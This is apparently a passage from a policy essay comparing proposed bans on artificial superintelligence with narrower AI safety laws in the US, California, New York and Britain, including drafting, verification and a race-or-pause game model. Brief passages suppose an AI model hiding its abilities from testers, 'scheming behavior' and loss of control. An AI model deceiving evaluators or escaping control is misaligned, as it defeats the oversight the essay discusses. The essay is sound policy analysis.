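| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban and a temporary pause | Sanders and House Democrats | In committee in both chambers |
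| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | 11 cosponsors from both parties | Trahan is rewriting it |
| S. 2938 | Compulsory government testing | Two Republican senators and one Democrat | In committee since September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The technical ability to shut a system down | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | No floor vote |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Not yet published in September 2026 | The Senate majority leader and a senior Democrat | In drafting |

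The narrow bills have wider support. Each has backers in both parties, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up the pending AI oversight bills. In November more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write such bills. This support has not yet produced a vote, but it is useful to campaigners because the four Republican votes that a Senate majority needs are much easier to imagine for incident reporting than for dissolving AI companies.

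Congress can act on AI when a measure is small and the victims are easy to picture. In 2025 it passed, and Trump signed, the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Other modest bills in the tracker, such as one against deceptive AI-generated material about election candidates, had not moved past introduction by August. The FRONTIER Act is also modest compared with a ban, so its subject and its opponents are probably bigger obstacles than the size of its demands.

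The FRONTIER Act is also becoming less narrow. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Trahan. The first draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. With a Democratic House, she can do without a Republican partner there, but she would still need Republicans in the Senate, and losing the bill's first Republican sponsor would make them harder to win over.

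Committee politics could delay both kinds of bill. Jeffries has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would normally take over as chair. She opposes a light-touch approach and wants strong federal standards with independent testing. Her AI framework would require developers to report promptly if they lost control of an autonomous system or discovered dangerous cyber capabilities. The narrow bills should fare better in her committee than under Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired it. The ban may get a hearing there, though nothing in her framework suggests that she would back it.

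Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. The framework recommends that Congress protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. None of these subjects has much to do with catastrophic risk. A bill that followed Daniels's advice closely could well pass, but it would achieve very little for a campaigner worried about superintelligence. Daniels also doubted that Democrats could follow the framework and still satisfy their voters.

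Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is more hopeful. Her institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, and she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" because the public is more engaged and states are passing their own laws. September's voluntary accord gives her argument some support, since the administration has already accepted external audits in principle. The president praises audits as self-policing and might sign a law making them compulsory if the companies asked him to, but supporting a ban would require a much larger change in his position.

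In the previous section's invented example, a campaign could add 10 percentage points to a narrow bill's chance of passing, which looks generous for a federal bill under Trump. If the true figure were 2 points, the narrow campaign's expected benefit would fall to a fifth, and a ban campaign would need to add only 0.04 points instead of 0.2 to match it. However, Trump could also veto a ban. If he were equally unlikely to sign either law, his opposition would reduce both campaigns' chances in the same proportion, without changing the comparison. Since he is somewhat more likely to sign an audit law than a ban, the narrow campaign keeps an advantage in Washington, though its absolute chance of success is smaller than its supporters tend to suggest.

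### California's two attempts

State bills are better evidence of what a bill must give up to pass, because California and New York have each considered a stronger and a weaker version of the same law. Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, wrote both the stronger SB 1047 and the weaker SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first on 29 September 2024 and signed the second exactly a year later.

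SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. The bill required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers that broke these rules.

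Wiener had already weakened the bill before it reached Newsom. In August 2024 legislators removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. They also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and eight California Democrats in Congress still opposed it. One of those Democrats, Ro Khanna, cosponsored the federal ban two years later. Newsom vetoed the bill despite the concessions.

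SB 53 began in early 2025 as a much smaller bill, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added transparency duties that summer, after experts appointed by Newsom recommended more openness from frontier developers. An earlier version also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the amended bill. OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, while several trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz stayed critical.

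The rules on publishing, reporting and whistleblowers remained, though most apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state block a model's release on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

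Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 do not fully explain why he later signed SB 53. He objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 has the same features, since most of its duties fall only on the richest developers. He more likely signed it because it left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the rule against dangerous releases, and because opposition then softened.

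But other things had changed too. The expert group had given Newsom a report he could cite, and developers faced similar transparency requirements in the European Union. Newsom has since gone further, signing an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reports. A bill as strong as SB 1047 might therefore have a better chance with him today, so his 2024 veto is weak evidence about what California would accept in 2027.

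### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by overwhelming majorities. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it through a second law, a common way for New York governors to bargain over bills. The amendments brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

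| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Rule against releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

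In New York's second bargain, the sponsors gave up the duty not to release dangerous models and most of the fines. They kept a reporting deadline stricter than California's and got in return a new office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which the June version had not provided. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it while asking for a federal standard.

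In both states, the governor insisted on a weaker law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 by roughly three votes to one, and New York's passed the June version of RAISE with hardly any opposition in the state senate. Since legislators had already voted for the stronger bills, narrowing them mattered mainly to the governors, who could refuse to sign and who heard directly from the companies. This matters for any campaign that plans to start with a large demand and settle for less. Wiener and the New York sponsors both did roughly that, and both ended up with a law.

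None of these four texts was a ban, however. They show that a governor who rejected a rule against unreasonably dangerous releases would accept a transparency rule. Both governors would probably have vetoed a ban in those years. But the states' experience doesn't show whether a ban campaign alongside these bills would have made the governors more or less willing to sign a stronger version.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, tried to win companies over by offering them a benefit rather than by deleting provisions. The state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and as first written the bill gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm their systems caused. That protection would have removed part of the legal liability that SB 1047 had been meant to strengthen, so developers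 might have gained more from the law than the public did.

Narrow laws will probably remain easier to pass in state legislatures than in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They think states may move faster than Congress. Each new state law makes Newsom's and Hochul's preferences less likely to be decisive, since a governor elsewhere might sign a bill that those two would not.

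### The British ban bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. He told Parliament that a superintelligent system would "amount to a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, restrict work on its precursors and require the government to seek a global ban.

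The bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbench member rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time for them and they usually lack government support. The House of Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them, and members who win a yearly ballot go first. If time runs out before members have debated a bill, a single objection can block it that day.

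British governments can make an exception and find parliamentary time for a private member's bill. They did so for the bills that abolished the death penalty for murder in 1965 and legalised abortion in 1967, both large and bitterly contested changes. The government's willingness to provide time matters much more in Britain than the size of the change a bill would make, so a ban campaign there needs above all to persuade ministers.

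A narrow demand has not obviously done better in the UK. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, despite its very large majority. ControlAI at least has a complete text before Parliament, which gives members something definite to support. The text does little to bring a law closer, though it may be more useful as publicity.

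### How hard opponents fight

The AI industry's election spending suggests that even a modest bill can meet strong resistance. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees opposed to most state regulation of AI, with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The act would not have stopped anyone from training a model of any size. Meta set up its own political committees and gave them tens of millions of dollars.

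Donors on the safety side gave later and in smaller amounts. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helped found the group. Most of the safety side's money has gone towards the narrower goals of transparency and safety standards, and none of the largest donors on either side was paying for a ban.

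The November results do not suggest that sponsoring AI regulation ruins a political career. Crowell & Moring report that Wiener won a seat in the House and wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections. William Lawrence won a Michigan district after making opposition to local data centres central to his campaign and calling for a pause on AI development. These wins do not show that the safety groups' money worked or that the industry's was wasted. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Tom's Hardware notes that much of the anger about AI concerned electricity bills and noise from data centres. Industry money can also have an effect without changing a result, if a legislator who has seen a colleague attacked decides to avoid AI legislation.

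Nobody has yet seen how hard the industry would fight a ban with a real chance of passing. Opponents have had little reason to spend money against the Sanders-Casar bill with Trump and a Republican Congress in its way, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. The companies would have far more to lose from the bill than from RAISE, since it could halt their main line of work and dissolve them for breaking the rules. It is reasonable to expect them to fight much harder once they take it seriously. ControlAI hopes to win cheaply, but it has not yet had to campaign against that kind of opposition.

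Still, narrowing the demand from a ban to a safety law may not reduce opposition proportionately. If $100 million is already available to fight transparency laws, narrowing a bill is unlikely to make that money go away. In California and New York, the largest developers softened their opposition only after legislators removed the provisions that could keep a model off the market, and some investors did not soften theirs even then. A bill that let a regulator block dangerous releases, but did not ban anything outright, could meet nearly as much industry opposition as a ban without attracting the public enthusiasm that a ban might.

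## Whether a ban can be drafted and enforced

A legislator can praise the idea of a ban and still refuse to vote for a badly worded bill. Loose wording also makes a bill easy to attack, because opponents can name a popular product it would outlaw. The British and American bills show that campaigners can put a ban into legal language, but it is less clear that this language would cover superintelligence, spare most other AI and let officials act before anyone has built the forbidden system.

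### Harm, ability or computing power

A law can define a forbidden AI system by the harm it could do, by its abilities or by the computing power used to train it. In the Sanders-Casar bill, the ban uses harm and ability, the clause on precursors such as deception uses ability, and the pause uses computing power. The table applies each test to OpenAI's Astra, to AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins) and to a model that someone trains below the computing threshold and improves later.

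| Test | Astra | AlphaFold | Small model improved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could disempower humanity | Experts would disagree | No | Only once someone shows the danger |
| Exceeds humans in most domains | Borderline | No | Once it reaches that level |
| Has a precursor ability | Probably | Possibly, if a regulator reads the clause strictly | Once testers find the ability |
| Took 10^25 operations to train | Almost certainly | No | No, unless later training takes it over the limit |

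The harm test most closely matches what campaigners fear, but it is the hardest to apply. OpenAI would deny that Astra could disempower humanity, and nobody could safely test whether it could.

Abilities are easier to test, and researchers already test many of them. But the tests require a system that is at least partly trained, so a developer might discover a violation only after committing it. Testing for precursor abilities gives earlier warning, but a ban based on them would cover more systems. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, but related tools can design new proteins, which a strict regulator might regard as help with biological weapons.

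Computing power is the one thing officials can check before training starts, but it measures a project's size, which is only a rough guide to its danger. In January 2025 a group at Berkeley took an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and, for less than $450, trained it to reason through difficult problems. The new model, Sky-T1, matched an early OpenAI reasoning model on several maths and coding tests. Training the original model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate, roughly a third of the bill's threshold, and the extra training added almost nothing. Sky-T1 was harmless, but a more dangerous model could stay under the limit in the same way.

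A careful drafter would probably use computing power to decide which developers must submit to tests, and the test results to decide which systems are forbidden. The Sanders-Casar bill partly does this with its threshold and licensing system. But a model that can deceive people might also hide its abilities from the testers.

### "Match or exceed"

The bill's sponsors have described its main definition in two ways, and the difference matters for products already on sale. In the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, the definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release introducing the bill, which Orlando Advocate republished, instead uses "exceeds" and "most domains". Stan likewise reports that under the introduced text, a system must beat humans in most domains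 or tasks to be covered.

Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a low threshold. A chatbot that translates, summarises contracts, writes working code and passes university exams arguably meets it, and several companies were selling such chatbots years before the bill. Greg Brockman's remark that Astra could qualify as AGI, and so equal human reasoning, would be close to an admission that Astra meets the bill's definition. The wording on easy modification could also cover weaker models that anyone can download and improve. On this reading, the bill would permanently outlaw much of today's industry, although Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call, that it would not pause all AI systems.

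The wording in the press release would cover far fewer systems. Most of today's chatbots would probably be legal, and Brockman's remark would prove little. Astra would be borderline, depending on which domains count and whether it is compared with an ordinary adult or with the best specialist in each field. A company's lawyers would argue for the specialist, and a prosecutor would argue for the ordinary adult. Congress would have to settle the point in the bill or leave it to the new department.

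The summary's clause on harm also covers systems capable of "undermining" the US government, while the press release mentions only overthrowing it. A system that could run a very effective disinformation campaign might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it.

The narrower definition is easier to defend if the aim is to stop only superintelligence. But by the time tests show that a system exceeds humans in most domains, someone has already built it. A ban that uses this definition therefore relies more on the precursor clause and the pause, which are the parts most likely to affect existing products.

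### The lawyer's objection

Some lawyers who share the fear of superintelligence object to bans that forbid an outcome, such as "anything that could cause human extinction". A company needs to know which acts to avoid, and such a rule doesn't specify any. Before training, the company can find experts to say its system poses no such danger. After training, prosecutors would have to prove that a catastrophe was possible even though none had happened. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a ban that carried a 20-year prison sentence would invite that challenge.

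These lawyers accept that a slogan can leave out technical details, but they want campaigners to be ready when a legislator asks for specifics, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a list of forbidden abilities. Otherwise the companies' lawyers will supply the specifics.

Precise rules can be evaded with small changes. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 listed particular guns and features, such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, and manufacturers sold very similar rifles without those features. An AI company could likewise keep its training runs just below a threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by listing dangerous chemicals for inspection while also forbidding any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. An AI ban could also combine a list with a general rule, but that rule could not depend on intention, because campaigners fear that a company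 will lose control of a superintelligence it built for ordinary commercial reasons.

Other supporters of a ban think it is too early to worry about wording, because political will comes first. The physicists who warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939 could not have drafted rules for uranium centrifuges, but governments wrote detailed controls once they took the danger seriously. These supporters also expect that leaders who are frightened of superintelligence will not let a company escape on a technicality. This is a reasonable plan for a movement trying to persuade heads of government, but it helps less in a congressional office, where staff reviewing a bill want to know whether it covers a company in their state.

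### Tegmark and Ball

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks drafting a ban is the easy part. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, he debated the prohibition proposed in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. His opponent, Dean Ball, is a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

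Ball's main objection was that Congress would have to define superintelligence in a statute and would end up banning things people want. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system will have largely solved mathematics, will be speeding up several sciences and AI research itself, and will be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He does not think such a system would necessarily be dangerous, but most definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He said that in practice legislators would pick some future model, perhaps the one after next, and declare it too frightening to allow.

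Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. Companies would not be allowed to sell a powerful system until they had satisfied independent experts that it was safe enough, as drug makers must do with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They would have to show, for example, that the system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons and that they could keep it under control.

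Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not have stopped a drug that damages the kidneys, so regulators make the company look for all the side effects. He wrongly claimed that thalidomide had more than a hundred thousand American victims, but the actual history supports his argument better. The drug harmed roughly ten thousand children worldwide, very few of them in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the company's evidence of safety inadequate and kept the drug off the market.

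Ball answered that regulators seldom ask a company to prove a negative. Aviation officials check many specific things, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than demanding proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody has an equivalent list for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark countered that regulators can set an overall limit and let companies work out how to meet it. He said the builder of a nuclear reactor, for example, must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. That works for reactors because engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance of losing control of a system more capable than themselves, so the first applicants would probably fail or argue for a weaker test.

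Ball also feared that a regulator with such broad powers would use them for more than preventing catastrophe, because workers and businesses threatened by AI would press it to refuse approval to systems that eliminate jobs. He did accept that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst disasters, because the damages could exceed everything a company owns.

He also pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system rather than a ban. The difference may be small at first, because nobody would get a licence unless they could show that a superintelligence is controllable, and the *Statement*'s prohibition is conditional anyway. But the Sanders-Casar ban is permanent, so Tegmark's defence applies better to the bill's licensing system than to its ban. A campaigner could demand a ban in public and draft a licensing law, provided the public would accept that a company might one day get a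 licence.

Ball's strongest argument is that scientists cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, and it would hold a monopoly, perhaps as a global governmental cartel. The *Statement*'s supporters need an answer to this, because they want to lift the ban once scientists know enough. Scientists could learn a good deal from weaker systems, but perhaps not enough to satisfy a sceptical public.

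### If one country stops alone

Ball doubted that other countries would cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that most criticism of a moratorium likewise concerns its feasibility, since many people agree that it would be desirable. The paper quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the *Statement* appeared.

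This argument holds only if China would keep pursuing superintelligence after the United States stops, and could build it without American chips or American research to imitate. Building it first would also have to bring a lasting advantage, and a Chinese superintelligence would have to be at least as bad for Americans as one built at home.

The first country to build a superintelligence gains an advantage only if developers can control it, and the fear behind the ban is that they can't. If they can, being first matters a great deal, but the case for a ban is much weaker. The objection to a one-country ban is strongest for people who think control is possible with enough time and care, because they want a careful country to have a long lead that it can use to work on safety. Trump told the United Nations that the United States leads China "by a lot", Roll Call reports. If he is right, the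 United States could pause for a while and stay ahead, though a permanent ban would eventually use up any lead.

The value of a British ban would depend almost entirely on whether other countries copied it. Pinsent Masons reports that Alex Sobel told Parliament an uncontrollable system developed within Britain's borders would put the country's security in jeopardy. A superintelligence developed in the United States could do so just as easily. A British ban would also mainly bind Google DeepMind, which could move the work abroad.

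### A model of when pausing pays

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to test the claim that a state always does better by racing. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses is slower but avoids this risk. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys, including responses from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

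A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states score −*C*, so *C* is the cost of disaster compared with the value of a safe win. *P* is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85). *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. A state does at least as well by pausing when:

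*C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1, if its rival pauses*

*C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1, if its rival races*

The table works these out for a few cases. Unless it says otherwise, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

| Case | Lowest *C* at which pausing pays if the rival pauses | Lowest *C* if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, more uncertain technology (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
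| Evenly matched, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any | 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose two evenly matched states think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, so that *C* is 2. If both pause, each has an expected score of 0.5. If one cheats by racing while the other pauses, it would win 82% of the time, but the risk of disaster brings its expected score down to 0.45, which is less than it would get by pausing. The state that pauses while the other races expects −0.06, and if both race, each expects about 0.13. Each would therefore pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and race if it did not. The paper calls this situation "Trust". If *C* is below 1.6, both states race whatever they expect of each other, and if it is above 8.9, both pause.

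The rows for unequal states are the most relevant to the Sanders-Casar bill's domestic pause. A clear leader gains by pausing once *C* reaches 1.4, even if its rival races. The follower uses the pause to catch up unless *C* is at least 3.6, in which case it pauses too. Many people would say that human extinction is far more than 3.6 times as bad as winning the race is good. If both governments believed that, an American pause could be in America's interest and China would have good reason to follow.

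It is doubtful that both governments recognise the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly do, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's order requiring developers to share their safety tests. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and he now says he will encourage superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues themselves see only limited room for a moratorium at present.

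The model also makes pausing look rather attractive, because a state that pauses runs no risk and can still win. A joint pause therefore ends with somebody building a safe superintelligence, which resembles the *Statement*'s conditional prohibition. Under a permanent ban nobody wins, and the model has no score for that result. The model also ties the speed a state gains by racing to the risk it takes. If the risk rises from 15% to 50%, an evenly matched state should pause alone only when *C* is about 73, because its reckless rival would be so much faster. In reality, a more dangerous technology isn't necessarily quicker to build.

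The paper lists other simplifications. Real states decide repeatedly, more than two may take part, and their leaders must consider elections. According to the paper, extra competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain. The paper is good evidence against the claim that racing always serves a state's interest, but it only weakly supports the claim that either government would gain from pausing today.

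### What inspectors would have to check

Roussel and colleagues treat verification as a separate practical obstacle, but it matters a great deal in the situation they call Trust, where each side would pause if it knew the other had paused. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Such an agreement would be much less than a ban but would need some of the same inspectors.

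Supporters of a ban would start enforcement with hardware. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so governments could keep a register of who buys them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. A halt on construction, such as the one in Sanders's data-centre bill, would be easier to verify because satellites can photograph building sites.

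Inspectors who found the chips would still have to work out what they were being used for. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and inspectors would need records from the chips, access to the site or both to tell the difference. The companies and their governments would worry that inspections could be used for spying. Inspectors would also have to test finished models for forbidden abilities, and each government would have to trust tests carried out on its rival's territory.

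A ban is harder to enforce against small projects. Countries that agree to control nuclear weapons can watch for enriched uranium, which is difficult to make in secret. Governments can monitor computing power in the same way only while superintelligence needs a lot of it. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a few hundred chips, inspectors would have to search ordinary offices and universities, or governments would have to keep the algorithms secret.

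Verification can be imperfect as long as it detects cheating soon enough for the other side to respond before the cheater gains much. This is easier if the ban stops development well short of superintelligence, because a cheater then has further to go. But a lower limit also forbids more of the AI that people already use.

### Thresholds in the narrow bills

Narrow bills need definitions too. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on compulsory testing, defines 15 terms, according to Congress Docket. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level in the Sanders-Casar pause, and the energy secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve. A developer could avoid the bill by keeping a model just below that threshold or by improving a smaller one later. California's SB 53 uses the same figure but also counts the computing power a developer uses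 for later improvements. That would bring some improved models under the law, but it would not catch an improvement that took as little computing power as Sky-T1's.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also contains some very loose language. Its definition of "adverse AI incidents" includes "scheming behavior" and a significant erosion of civil liberties or markets, and lawyers could argue for years about what either means. The bill has its own definition of artificial superintelligence, based on superhuman performance and the ability to operate independently for long periods, so the objection that Congress cannot define superintelligence applies to this bill too.

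Mistakes in a narrow bill usually do less harm. If a reporting law covers a harmless model, the developer files some unnecessary paperwork, but under a ban the company could face dissolution and its managers prison. A loophole in a reporting law deprives officials of information, whereas a loophole in a ban could let someone build the system the law was meant to prevent. A ban therefore needs more accurate drafting, both to exclude harmless models and to avoid loopholes. S. 2938 leaves more room to learn along the way, and the text on Congress.wiki lists among its purposes giving Congress the data it needs to oversee AI.

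The narrow bills also largely avoid the one-country objection, since American companies could keep developing AI while complying. Critics still complain that compliance slows the companies down, but the United States can require incident reports from OpenAI without a treaty with China. A domestic regulator would still have to check that the reports are true, since a company has obvious reasons to leave out its worst results.

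Some provisions fall between the two kinds of law. SB 1047's rule against releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm defined the prohibited models by outcome, so it was open to much the same objection as a ban on systems that could disempower humanity. A narrow bill strong enough to keep a dangerous system off the market needs someone to decide what counts as dangerous, and its drafters would have to answer many of the questions that Ball put to Tegmark.

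## How each demand affects the credibility of those who make it

Legislators judge the people who bring a proposal as well as the proposal itself, and they remember that judgement when the same people return with another bill. A campaigner choosing between a ban and an audit law therefore has to consider how asking for each would affect the way legislators receive the next request.

Members of Congress and their staff cover dozens of subjects and can rarely check a claim about AI themselves. They judge visitors by quicker signs, such as whether a visitor knows which committee handles the issue and whether respected scientists agree with her. A demand that sounds extreme may count against her, and an aide who thinks her support for a ban shows poor judgement will probably discount her views on whistleblowers too. But a visitor who states an alarming belief calmly and answers questions well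 may earn more trust than one who seems to be holding something back.

Even a modest effect on reputation could matter. In the earlier invented example, the narrow campaign was worth 0.02 percentage points of risk, and the ban campaign's break-even point was 0.2. Suppose that asking for a ban made a group a quarter less effective in its next four narrow campaigns. The group would lose another 0.02 points, which would double the break-even point to 0.4. If asking for a ban instead made the group a quarter more effective in those campaigns, the ban campaign would be worth as much as the narrow one, even if the ban had no chance of passing.

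### Whether radical ideas discredit their supporters

Advocates of bold demands often talk about the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public treat as acceptable to discuss. They hope that asking for something outside the window will widen it. Some people who work on AI policy think this image is misleading because it hides the risk that a radical proposal could narrow the window instead. They argue that busy policymakers rely on signs of credibility and consensus, so such a proposal can make its supporters, their allies and their other ideas look unreasonable.

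The critics admit that they know of little systematic evidence either way. They base their view mainly on the habits of groups that seem to do well in Washington and on reactions to one article. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. People in Washington kept citing "bombing data centres" as an example of an extreme idea. Some used it to make milder proposals look sensible and others treated it as proof that people who fear extinction do not understand politics, but nobody has counted which use was more common.

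An advocate on the other side asked between 20 and 40 policymakers outside the AI safety movement what annoyed them about meetings. None complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about people who didn't understand that their idea was moving slowly because it needed approval from one committee and money from another. The advocate concluded that people lose credibility by being uninformed or rude, wasting time, explaining things badly, and making no specific request.

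These conversations are better evidence than a general impression, but they were informal, and a polite official may not tell visitors with radical ideas that their ideas are annoying. Experiments on radical groups do not settle the question either, because they mostly measure public opinion.

The two accounts are also compatible to some extent, because a radical proposal is harder to present competently. A campaigner who wants to amend an existing reporting law has to understand that law, while one who wants a new agency to license training runs needs answers about its budget, its legal powers and the several committees that would claim authority over it. A ban campaigner therefore has to know more than an audit campaigner to make an equally good impression. Campaigners can prepare for this, and having a complete bill to discuss should help if they know what its definitions cover.

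The critics had little objection to warnings. They welcomed the one-sentence statement of 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Geoffrey Hinton's decision to leave Google and speak about the danger. They objected to demands that particular governments take specific drastic steps. An advocate can be frank about extinction without asking for a ban, so evidence that legislators accept frank warnings does not show that they accept calls for a ban.

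### The case for speaking bluntly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI president Nate Soares argues that people in AI policy are much too timid about what they believe. He thinks that if an advocate seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. They are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as a serious danger that Nobel laureates and heads of AI laboratories also recognise.

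Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years. The guests had underestimated what he was ready to hear.

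Soares also describes the reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Soares acknowledges that other groups responded less well. Few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but when he wrote, none would endorse it in public. They evidently saw some of the risk to their reputations that critics of radical demands describe, even though endorsing a book is a much smaller commitment than voting for a ban.

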